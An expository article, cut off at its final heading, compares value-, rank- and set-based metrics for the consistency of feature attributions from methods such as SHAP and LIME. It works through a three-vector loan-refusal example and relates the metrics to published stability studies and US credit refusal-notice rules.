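# Magnitude-based and rank-based metrics for the consistency of feature attributions

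## Feature attributions and what it means for them to be consistent

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a column in a table, say, or a word in a text) a number for how much it contributed to that output. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these numbers to justify decisions to the people they affect. Many methods rely on random sampling, so researchers also study their consistency, meaning how closely two explanations that should agree do agree. The result can depend on how the two lists of numbers are compared, because two explanations can have almost identical values but differ considerably in which features rank highest.

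### The attribution vector

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. The average estimate is 0.20. One applicant gets 0.85, and the bank refuses the loan. An attribution method divides the difference of 0.65 among the model's six features. The result might be 0.40 for missed payments, 0.06 for low savings, 0.055 for the size of the loan, 0.05 for its duration, 0.045 for other open loans and 0.04 for a short time in the current job. This list of one number per feature is the attribution vector. All six numbers are positive because every feature pushed the estimate up. A long and steady job would probably have pulled it down and received a negative number.

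Most people who receive an explanation see a list of the features that mattered most, normally ranked by absolute attribution, ignoring the sign. The top-k set is the k features with the largest absolute attributions, in any order. This set is the useful part of the explanation for a refused applicant because it suggests what to change before applying again. It can also be unstable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a refusal from a German credit dataset for which two runs of the same software, on the same model and applicant, gave top-3 sets with no feature in common.

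### How SHAP and LIME produce the numbers

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which treats features as players in a game and builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. To find the contribution of low savings, for example, one picks a coalition (a subset) of the other features and measures how much the model's output changes when the savings are known in addition to those features. The Shapley value is a weighted average of this change over all coalitions of the other features. With d features in total, a coalition S gets the weight |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!, which is equivalent to averaging over every order in which the features could join. The contributions of all features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

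Most models cannot run with missing values, so SHAP fills in the absent features with values from other records, called the background data, and averages the model's outputs. For example, to estimate the effect of a good payment history on its own, SHAP keeps that history and takes the savings and loan size from other applicants.

For a fixed model, input and background distribution, there is exactly one vector of Shapley values, but it is hard to compute. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, reaching 65,536 at sixteen features, and each coalition needs a model output for every background row. Practical versions of SHAP therefore sample coalitions and background rows. Hwang and colleagues used 100 background rows and at most 1,024 coalitions in their main experiments. That limit covers every coalition when there are ten features or fewer, so reruns differ mainly because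 they draw different background rows. With sixteen features, the sampled coalitions also differ between reruns.

LIME, as described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), generates random variants of the input by switching parts of it off, runs the model on each variant, and gives more weight to variants close to the original. It then selects a handful of features and fits a linear model to the weighted results. The coefficients of this linear model are the attributions. Each rerun draws new variants and so fits a slightly different linear model. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that tabular data adds another source of randomness, because the software sorts numerical values into bins and then draws a random value from within each bin.

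Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weighting. However, *S-LIME* (2021) reports repeated runs on a breast cancer dataset in which even the top three features came out in different orders. It attributes this partly to the selection step, where the penalty that keeps the linear model small also makes it more likely to pick up spurious features. Larger samples reduce the noise, but each extra variant requires another query to the model, which *BayLIME* (2020) argues can be impractical where the application needs a quick response.

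SHAP values do not always vary noticeably between runs. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several methods 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets. On two of the datasets, the SHAP values were identical across runs up to decimal precision, which they attribute to the large sample size. Such exact agreement also implies that the background rows stayed the same. Whether SHAP values change on a rerun therefore depends on the background and sampling budget.

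Fixing the random seed is a trivial way to make reruns identical. *Explainability Fact Sheets* lists this as an option for LIME but adds that, ideally, the explanations would barely differ whatever the sample. This second standard is more demanding, and it is the one that matters to the applicant, because a fixed seed only repeats the same random sample and doesn't make the explanation more accurate.

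### Four comparisons that share a name

Researchers use "consistency" and "stability" for at least four kinds of comparison between two explanations, and they do not agree on which term to use for which comparison. The comparisons differ in what changes between the two explanations, and so in how much disagreement to expect.

The simplest of the four comparisons is the rerun, which applies the same method to the same model and input again. Honegger, in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), takes it as an axiom that identical objects must have identical explanations, and argues that a method which violates this cannot be accurate because its output contains a random element. That seems too strong, since an estimate with very little noise can still be very accurate. Visani, Bagli and colleagues, in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), require only that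 repeated explanations be statistically equal. Still, Honegger's axiom is the right ideal, because a rerun is the only one of the four comparisons that ought to show no change.

Rerunning SHAP with new background rows can change what is being estimated, because the background is part of the definition of the Shapley values, a point Hwang and colleagues raise. This happens when someone deliberately swaps one background population for another. But when the rows are a random sample standing in for the whole training set, the quantity being estimated stays the same and the difference between runs is sampling error.

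Retraining a model with a different random seed can produce one that is equally accurate but works differently inside. If one model relies on savings and the other on payment history, good explanations of the two should differ. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022), a review, collects narrower requirements from the literature. For explanation methods that observe only inputs and outputs, two models that give the same output for every input should get the same explanation. Models trained from different seeds should get the same explanation when they follow the same reasoning path. Two models can be equally accurate without giving the same outputs or following the same reasoning path, so a change in explanation after retraining may correctly reflect a change in the model.

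A third group of studies perturbs the input slightly. The explanation should change little when the input changes a little and the model's response hardly changes. In their review, Nauta and colleagues call this property continuity and distinguish it from consistency, as do Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) in *Unifying VXAI*, a later review that sorts evaluation metrics from 362 publications. Honegger calls it stability. Conti and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues criticized early stability scores for assuming that the model behaves alike on any two nearby inputs. Agarwal and colleagues proposed scores that instead measure the change in the explanation relative to the change in the model's internal representations or outputs. If a decision-tree threshold separates two similar applicants, their explanations can properly differ. Honegger also has an axiom that non-identical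 objects cannot have identical explanations. Without some such requirement, a method that returned the same vector for every applicant would pass every stability test.

Finally, one can keep the model and input fixed and change the method, for instance from LIME to SHAP. The two vectors then estimate different quantities. Lundberg and Lee show that a regression like LIME's recovers Shapley values under one particular weighting of the variants, and that LIME's heuristic choices do not produce that weighting. The two methods can therefore disagree even with unlimited samples. This disagreement is a problem for someone who has to pick one explanation, but it does not show that either method is noisy.

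These comparisons are easy to mix up in practice. A common stability analysis reruns the whole pipeline, training included, and reports one overall spread, which leaves open whether the model or the explanation method moved. (To add to the confusion, Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for something else again: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. That is a property of the attribution rule, and a noisy estimate of SHAP values can have plenty of run-to-run variation while the rule itself satisfies it.)

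### Values, order and top set

Whatever produced the two vectors, we can compare their values, the order in which they rank the features, and the sets of features they rank highest. This three-way division goes back at least to the abstract of a conference paper, Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2005). It also appears in their journal article, *Stability of feature selection algorithms* (Kalousis, Prados and Hilario, 2006; online December 2006, in print 2007).

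Kalousis and colleagues studied feature selection, which means picking a few useful features out of thousands. In genomics and proteomics, biologists may spend years in the laboratory studying the features an algorithm picks, and they lose confidence when a slight change in the data radically changes the selection. Kalousis and colleagues distinguished three forms the algorithm's output can take: a weight for each feature, a rank for each feature, or a subset of features. Weights determine a ranking, and a ranking with a cut-off determines a subset, but each step loses information. They measured similarity with Pearson's correlation for weights, Spearman's for ranks, and a measure of overlap for subsets. They ran the selection algorithms on ten overlapping portions of the training data and averaged each score over all pairs of runs.

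The three scores could contradict each other. For one selection algorithm on a colon cancer dataset, the average similarity was 0.76 for weights, 0.11 for ranks and 0.49 for the top ten features. Much of this difference arose because the algorithm gave about 94 per cent of the features a weight of exactly zero. Those zeros matched from run to run, which kept the weight score high, but the tied features were ranked in a random order each time. Attributions for a loan model with a dozen features will not normally contain so many tied zeros, so the scores cannot be expected to differ by the same amount. The same output can still appear fairly stable or close to random, depending on which of the three legitimate comparisons is used.

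Unlike the feature-selection rankings in those experiments, which described a whole dataset and varied with the training data, an attribution vector describes one prediction, can vary for any of the four reasons above, and has signed values. The same division of metrics otherwise applies to attributions. A magnitude-based metric uses the attribution values, a rank-based metric uses only the order of the features, and a set-based metric uses only which features are in the top-k set. Since the order and the set are normally based on absolute values, a feature whose attribution moves from 0.05 to −0.05 keeps its place in both, though its meaning for the applicant has reversed.

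### Three vectors to compare

The refused loan can serve as a test case. Vector A in the table is the explanation already given, and B and C are two other explanations to compare with it.

| Feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Low savings | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Size of loan | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Duration of loan | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Other open loans | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
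| Short time in job | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

B still ranks missed payments first, with the same value as in A, but reverses the order of the other features. No value changes much. But an applicant who sees only the top two features would learn from A that the problems were missed payments and low savings, and from B that they were missed payments and a short time in the job.

C keeps the order of A and changes a single number. Missed payments, which dominated the refusal in A, are now barely ahead of low savings. The applicant would see the same ranked list on the screen, but the advice should differ because no single feature in C stands out as the thing to fix. *BayLIME* notes that its own rank-based score cannot distinguish explanations with the same ranking but different values, and adds a second score based on how widely each feature's value spreads over repeated runs.

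SHAP contributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's estimate and the average estimate. A and B both add up to 0.65, so they could be two SHAP runs on the same refusal. C adds up to 0.32, so it would have to come from a different model, a different method, or a background population with a much higher average risk.

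## The case for comparing attribution values

The simplest argument for comparing values is that a rank-based metric does not detect the change from A to C, in which the effect of missed payments on the applicant's estimated risk falls from 40 percentage points to 7. SHAP attributions have the same unit as the model's output, here a probability of default, so the difference between two attributions is also in percentage points. Ranks have no unit, so the step from first to second place can represent 34 points in A and only 1 point in C.

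The unit also makes the numbers checkable, because SHAP values have to add up to a known total. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that accumulates the model's gradients from a baseline input to the actual one, has the same property. Wang and Kong (2022) call it completeness in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes tests that compare the sum of the attributions with the change in output from the baseline. Ideally the two match exactly, but a ranked list can't be tested this way because it leaves out the values.

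The argument is weaker for methods without this property. LIME coefficients and raw gradients have their own scales, so the distance between a LIME vector and a SHAP vector partly reflects a difference in units. Comparing them requires rescaling both vectors first or using a score that ignores scale.

B is the harder case for this position because it changes the top two features that the applicant sees. But it moves only three points of risk from low savings and loan size to other open loans and job tenure, less than 5 per cent of the 65-point total. A defender of comparing values would blame the display, because it leaves out the numbers and so the applicant can't see that the five lesser features all count for about the same.

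### Three scores on the loan example

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. Four attributions differ between A and B, by 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, so the distance is √0.001, or 0.032. Only the attribution for missed payments differs between A and C, so the distance is that difference, 0.33.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors a and b. It equals Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries.

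| Score | A and B | A and C | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (0 = identical) | 0.032 | 0.33 | Nothing |
| Cosine similarity (1 = same direction) | 0.997 | 0.74 | Overall scale |
| Pearson correlation (1 = perfect linear relation) | 0.995 | 0.79 | Overall scale and a constant offset |

By all three metrics, B is much closer to A than C is. The metrics differ in which changes they detect. If we halve every attribution in A, the cosine with the original is still 1. If we instead add 0.05 to every attribution, Pearson is still 1 and cosine drops only to 0.98, even though the weight of missed payments falls from ten times that of a short time in the job to five times.

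For two SHAP explanations of the same prediction with the same baseline, neither change can occur alone, because the attributions must sum to 0.65, but the two can occur together. Halving every attribution in A and then adding about 0.054 to each keeps the sum at 0.65 but reduces missed payments from 0.40 to 0.25. The Euclidean distance from A is then 0.16, five times the distance from A to B, yet the Pearson correlation is exactly 1. So even where completeness holds, Pearson correlation can stay at 1 despite a large loss of emphasis, while cosine similarity drops to 0.94 in this example.

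Pearson also behaves erratically when the attributions are nearly equal, and Wang and Kong criticize it for this. In the loan example, the five attributions other than missed payments have a cosine of 0.96 between A and B but a Pearson correlation of −1. Including missed payments raises Pearson to 0.995, because its attribution is similarly large in both explanations and outweighs the reversal of the other five.

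Similarity scores also have no obvious scale. The main reason for the refusal has nearly vanished in one pair whose cosine is still 0.74, which could be mistaken for fair agreement. When all attributions are positive, cosine cannot fall below zero, and even an uninformative vector with the same value for all six features has a cosine of 0.64 with A. Euclidean distance is easier to interpret here because it is in the same unit as the attributions.

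### Continuity, training and guarantees

Value scores change gradually. In A, the attribution is 0.06 for low savings and 0.055 for loan size. As the attribution for loan size gradually increases, the Euclidean distance from A increases with it. A rank-based metric stays at perfect agreement until loan size overtakes savings, then drops abruptly. Kendall's correlation, for instance, is the number of feature pairs that two explanations put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six features make 15 pairs, so this one swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.87.

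The jumps are an obstacle to training. Away from ties, a tiny change in the attributions doesn't affect Kendall's correlation, so its gradient is zero, and at ties the gradient doesn't exist. Gradient descent therefore has no direction to follow. This makes it harder to protect image classifiers against attribution attacks, which add imperceptible noise to an image to change its explanation but not its predicted label. Wang and Kong report that earlier defences therefore penalized a value distance or maximized Pearson correlation during training. Their own defence adds the penalty λ(1 − cos) to the training loss, where cos is the cosine similarity between the integrated gradients of the original and the perturbed image, and λ is the penalty's weight. They chose cosine because a theorem links it, under certain assumptions, to the expected Kendall's correlation.

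The results are uneven. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adding the cosine penalty to TRADES, an adversarial-training method, raised Kendall's correlation under attack from 0.21 to 0.45 and the overlap of the top 100 pixels from 36 to 56 per cent. A Pearson penalty did nearly as well, reaching 0.43 and 52 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the cosine penalty barely changed Kendall's correlation (0.690 to 0.694), and the Pearson penalty lowered it to 0.52. With standard adversarial training on MNIST, the cosine penalty slightly lowered both scores.

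Wang and Kong train on attribution values but judge success by the order of the pixels and the top-k set, so their value score is a proxy for the rank score. Differentiability is a good reason to train against a value score, but it doesn't determine which score to report.

Continuity also makes it possible to bound how much an attribution changes when the input changes. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves such a bound for SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of the input, and for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. When the input moves by some distance, the attribution vector moves by at most L times that distance, with L = ∇f_max/(2σ), where ∇f_max is the largest gradient of the model and σ is the spread of the noise. The bound is looser for a steeper model or less noise, but it does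 not depend on the number of features. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) justifies its reliability metric with a similar bound, which multiplies how fast the model's output can change with the input by how fast the explanation can change with the output. No bound of this form can hold for the ranking in general, since two tied features can trade places after an arbitrarily small change.

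### Stability scores built on value distances

The bounds above limit how fast an explanation can change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this rate into a score that researchers can estimate for any explanation method. Write e(x) for the attribution vector of input x. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x.

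The estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. It covers only a neighbourhood of the input because very different inputs are not expected to have similar explanations. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart on a standardized scale, the ratio is 0.32 when they receive explanations A and B, and 3.3 when they receive A and C.

Finding the maximum is hard because most explanation methods provide no gradients and each call takes a lot of computation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for it with Bayesian optimization, allowing 200 calls for most methods but 40 for LIME and SHAP. For categorical data, where tiny perturbations make little sense, they proposed a weaker version that takes the maximum over real test examples within distance ε. They gave no ideal value for either version and used the scores only to compare methods.

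Most of the methods they tested did badly. One classifier gave an image of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, yet the two gradient maps were very different. Methods that query the model on perturbed inputs, such as LIME, were less stable than gradient methods. Sampling noise may explain part of this. With LIME, the numerator does not shrink to zero as two inputs get closer, because even a rerun on the same input gives a different vector. If rerun noise alone accounts for the 0.032 difference between A and B, the ratio is 0.32 for inputs 0.1 apart and 32 for inputs 0.001 apart. The score then mixes two sources of variation that the previous section kept separate.

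The local Lipschitz estimate also does not account for the model's behaviour. If the neighbour with explanation C has the same baseline of 0.20, the neighbour's estimated risk is 0.52, against 0.85 for the first applicant. The ratio of 3.3 reflects this difference, although a cut-off of 0.5 would put both in the same class. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed three relative stability scores to address this weakness.

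The three scores share a numerator, ‖(e(x) − e(x′))/e(x)‖, where the division is feature by feature. It measures the percentage change in each attribution, so that methods with very different ranges become comparable. The denominators differ:

- Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input.
- Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the model's internal representation, such as the activations of a hidden layer.
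- Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's raw output scores (logits).

Each metric takes the maximum over small perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged. If the denominator is close to zero, a small constant replaces it. Despite the name, a higher score means a less stable explanation.

Using percentages makes the change from A to B look almost as unstable as the change from A to C, although their Euclidean distances differ tenfold. From A to C, one attribution falls by 82.5 per cent, so the numerator is 0.83. From A to B, the attribution for job tenure rises by half, the one for savings falls by a third, and two others change by about a fifth, so the numerator is 0.67. Relative output stability even rates the change from A to B as the less stable of the two. If the raw score is the log-odds of default, the output changes by 1.65 between A and C, which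 gives a score of 0.50. The output does not change between A and B, so with a minimum denominator of, say, 0.01, the score is 67. This result is defensible, since the explanation changed and the prediction didn't, but it shows that comparing values can mean different things. Percentages give small attributions as much weight as large ones, which defenders of comparing values normally want to avoid.

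Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods, including a random control, on credit, bail and income data, with 100 test points per dataset and 50 perturbations of each. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output scores, by 12.7 per cent on average. Median instability was lower on the input score than on the other two for every method, but this provides little information about the methods because each score divides by a different quantity.

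There is also disagreement about what an explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. But they argue that if someone also wants to understand the underlying phenomenon, the explanation may need to be more robust than the model. On that view, an explanation that reflects every change in the model's behaviour is flawed. So whether the neighbour's explanation C counts against the method depends on what the bank wants the explanation for.

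### The same complaint in tests of faithfulness

Researchers who study faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model, have also argued against relying on order. A common test for image explanations starts from a blurred picture, restores the pixels in descending order of attribution, and records how quickly the model's confidence returns. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, point out that adding a constant to every attribution leaves the result of this test unchanged. In their view, multiplying by a constant is harmless because it preserves the ratio between any two attributions, but adding one is not. By that standard, cosine similarity is right to ignore scaling, but Pearson correlation also ignores an added constant, which it should not.

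Their remedy, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), compares two curves as pixels are restored. One is the model's response so far, and the other is the restored pixels' share of the total attribution. The score is the average model response minus the average gap between the curves. In their example of a warplane, the order-only test scores a noisy attribution map higher than a much cleaner one, 0.992 to 0.975. The average gap is 0.183 for the noisy map and 0.067 for the clean one, so MAS scores the clean map higher, 0.908 to 0.809.

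Part of the evidence for MAS is circular. Five order-only scores do not react to a constant offset while MAS does, but MAS was designed to react to it. A less circular test checks whether a score ranks the same attribution methods in the same order on every image. On ImageNet photographs with one standard network, agreement across images (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.479 for the order-only insertion test to 0.634 for the MAS version. However, the methods picked for this test produce very different-looking maps, and a score that penalizes noise will sort noisy and clean maps the same way each time. This makes MAS repeatable, but the clean map could still be wrong about the model.

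*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating* (2023) had already criticized such tests for using the ranking and disregarding the values. For text, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) added attribution magnitudes to two existing tests and measured the rate at which each version distinguished real explanations from random ones. The rate rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for one test and from 0.349 to 0.462 for the other. The improvement held in 16 of 18 cases, though neither final figure is impressive. All of this work compares an explanation with a model rather than with another explanation. It supports the premise that magnitudes carry information, but it doesn't establish how much weight they should have when two explanations disagree.

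### What researchers use in practice

Recent studies often score consistency by measuring distances between attribution values, and many use ranks or top-k sets. Correlating the values seems to be less common than measuring distances, despite the common claim that correlation is the usual method.

The Quantus toolkit's *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists the local Lipschitz estimate, all three relative stability scores, Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity. The last two take the largest and the average distance, respectively, between the original explanation and those of perturbed inputs, without dividing by the change in the input. Another toolkit, BEExAI, prefers Max-Sensitivity because the local Lipschitz estimate can be unbounded for neural networks.

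Several recent papers make the same choice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses both sensitivity scores, as does *DocXEval* (2026) for models that read documents. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the average version, but computes it for only 100 of its 1,000 images because it requires so much computation.

The local Lipschitz estimate is also still in use. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies it to satellite images alongside Avg-Sensitivity, and *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the version based on real neighbouring examples. *There is More to Attention* (2025) pairs it with a newer score that penalizes an explanation for changing when the model's behaviour does not, a concern close to that of Agarwal and colleagues. Their own three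 scores appear in *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), a study of models that recognize human activities from skeleton data. Conti and colleagues discuss both families as background but instead measure the overlap between the distributions of attributions across reruns.

Value correlation can be useful. *Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) checks whether the attribution of a group of edits equals the sum of the individual attributions, which requires values because ranks cannot be added. It reports both Pearson correlation and the rank-based Spearman correlation.

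Image-robustness research has long used rank-based metrics. According to Wang and Kong, all the earlier studies of attribution robustness they cite use Kendall's correlation as a key measure, and top-k overlap often appears alongside it. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) combine structural similarity (which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two attribution maps) with rank correlation and top-k Jaccard, computing all three only for perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged.

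Rank scores are also used for data other than images. *MCIR* (2026) uses Kendall's correlation and top-k Jaccard distance to compare the full version of its method with a lightweight one. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses Spearman's and Kendall's correlations for tabular data and structural similarity for images. Mikriukov and colleagues chose rank correlations for tabular data because they do not depend on scale and emphasize the relative importance of features. Both reasons apply equally to cosine similarity, which ignores overall scale and preserves the ratios between features.

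## The case for comparing the top-ranked features

People who use explanations mostly read a short list of features, which is a better reason for comparing ranks than independence from scale. If two explanations list different features, readers form different beliefs about the model, even when every feature's value is nearly the same in both. How much this counts against B depends on what readers look at.

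### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for half an hour each in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024). All worked for US technology or financial services companies and used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

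The interviewers asked the 25 participants what makes two explanations disagree. The most common answer, given by 21 of them (84 per cent), was a difference in the set of top features. These participants called the set "the most critical piece of information" they rely on, and typically looked at the top five to ten features. The next most common answers were opposite signs on a top feature (76 per cent), a different order among the top features (72 per cent) and a different order for particular features of interest (64 per cent). For instance, one participant often checks whether salary counts for more than credit score in loan approvals.

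Participants did not judge disagreement by the attribution values, and 24 of the 25 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. That is true of LIME and SHAP, whose units differ, but two SHAP runs on the same refusal use the same unit. The interviews are good evidence that data scientists care about the top features, but much weaker evidence that they would ignore a large change in values between reruns. The interviews also did not include the people who receive the decisions.

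In a second, online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a model that predicts reoffending. In 68 per cent of the responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna and colleagues had picked the pairs to cover various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods disagree. Bars also showed the size of every attribution, so it is unclear whether participants were reacting to the order or to the values.

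Krishna and colleagues turned the interview answers into six metrics. The table gives their values for A and B, using the top three features for the first four metrics and all six features for the last two.

| Metric | What it measures | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both explanations include | 0.33 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that both put in the same place | 0.33 |
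| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that both include with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k with the same place and the same sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over a chosen set of features | −0.14 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.33 |

The first four scores are equal because A and B share only one top-three feature, missed payments, and it has the same rank and sign in both.

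### What a refused applicant learns

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses a loan to state the specific principal reasons, so the explanation is a short list. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that notices giving these reasons make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination.

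The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official commentary on the regulation. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, as of August 2026, lenders don't have to give any particular number of reasons, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may name "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB's sample form presents the principal reasons as a checklist.

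A tick list has no order and no values, so it is natural to compare two notices as sets of reasons. With four reasons, a notice based on A would list missed payments, low savings, loan size and loan duration. A notice based on B would list missed payments, loan duration, other open loans and a short time in the job. Half the reasons change, although only three points of risk have moved.

The rule doesn't fully support using a fixed k, because a notice must include every principal reason and the regulation leaves open how many there are. In both A and B, missed payments account for 0.40 of the 0.65, so a lender might argue that they are the only principal reason. The two notices would then be identical. The lender needs the attribution values to decide how many reasons are principal, even though the notice doesn't show them.

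Ranking features by absolute attribution creates another complication. Only factors that hurt the applicant can be reasons for refusal, but a top-k set ranked this way can also include features that helped, such as a long and steady job. A measure of how stable the notices are should therefore rank features by how far they raised the estimated risk. This makes no difference in the loan example, where all the attributions are positive. One method the CFPB accepts for selecting reasons is to take the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, and it also accepts any method with substantially similar results. It is unclear whether two SHAP runs with different top-four features would both meet that standard.

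Recent policy changes have left the duty to give reasons in place. The CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on refusal notices and complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the circular was only guidance on Regulation B. The three main amendments to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

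### Comparing top-k sets

The two common set-based metrics both depend on s, the number of features that two top-k sets share. Feature agreement is s/k. Jaccard distance is 1 − s/(2k − s), because the two sets together contain 2k − s different features. The top three features of A and the top three of B include five different features, one of which is shared, so their Jaccard distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

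At k = 3, Jaccard distance has only four possible values:

| Shared features | Feature agreement | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

For a single pair of explanations, feature agreement and Jaccard distance carry the same information, but their averages can rank methods differently. When the top three features are compared, losing the first shared feature raises Jaccard distance by 0.5, while losing the last raises it by only 0.2. Suppose one method's reruns always share two of the top three features, while another's share all three half the time and only one the other half. Average feature agreement is 0.67 for both methods, but average Jaccard distance is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Reporting how often each value occurs, as Hwang and colleagues do for the top three, is more informative than reporting an average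 because there are so few possible values.

The choice of k matters much more than the choice between these two metrics. For A and B, the Jaccard distance is 0 at k = 1, 0.67 at k = 2, 0.8 at k = 3, 0.67 at k = 4, 0.33 at k = 5 and 0 at k = 6. A researcher who picked k after seeing the results could therefore report either perfect agreement or strong disagreement. The best protection is to set k according to how the explanation will be used, for example four for a US refusal notice or the number of features shown on a dashboard, and to report results for neighbouring values of k as well.

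### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two top-k sets drawn at random from d features share k²/d features on average, because each of the k features in the first set has a k/d chance of being in the second. With six features and k = 3, the expected overlap is 1.5. A and B share only one feature, so they overlap less than two random sets would on average. With twenty features and the same k, the expected overlap would be 0.45, and one shared feature would be more than expected by chance.

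Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features about criminal defendants. They computed the top-k metrics at k = 5. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be slightly higher than the other scores. But two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random sets would average 0.71. Random rankings would average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, 0.14 on rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation. At least part of the difference between the metrics therefore comes from the different scores that random rankings would get on each.

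The number of features matters in the same way when comparing datasets. Krishna and colleagues found lower rank agreement on the German Credit data, which has twenty features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. They suggest that more features allow more possible rankings, which makes a match less likely. Chance agreement falls from 1/7 to 1/20, which supports this. For news articles, where each word is a feature, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which is very low, but random rankings of about 44 words would average only 0.02.

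The usual correction subtracts the expected overlap and rescales the result so that identical sets still score 1:

corrected overlap = (s − k²/d) / (k − k²/d).

For A and B at k = 3, this gives (1 − 1.5)/(3 − 1.5), or −0.33. In a model with twenty features, the same overlap would give 0.22. On COMPAS, sharing four of the top five features gives an uncorrected score of 0.8 but a corrected score of only 0.30.

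This formula is the simplest case of a stability measure that Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown proposed for feature selection in 2018. Their version handles any number of runs and selected sets of different sizes. It compares how much the selection of each feature varies between runs with how much it would vary if each run picked the same number of features at random.

The correction is useful for comparing results across datasets or values of k, but it crudely assumes that every feature is equally likely to reach the top. Missed payments, for example, will rank first in almost any reasonable explanation of the refusal. If we fix missed payments in first place and draw the other two features at random, the expected overlap rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Hwang and colleagues use a different null model for rankings, which randomly perturbs a shared order.

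Many studies do not correct for chance. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) retrained models on different random splits of the data and compared the feature rankings using three top-k scores, none of them corrected. The datasets in these comparisons range from 7 features to more than 13,000. For one of the scores, average overlap, random top-5 lists would average 0.43 on the smallest dataset and almost zero on the largest. However, chance cannot explain their most striking contrast, because it occurs within a single dataset. On DNA sequencing data, one importance method for random forests had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method stayed below 0.3.

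### Comparing the whole order

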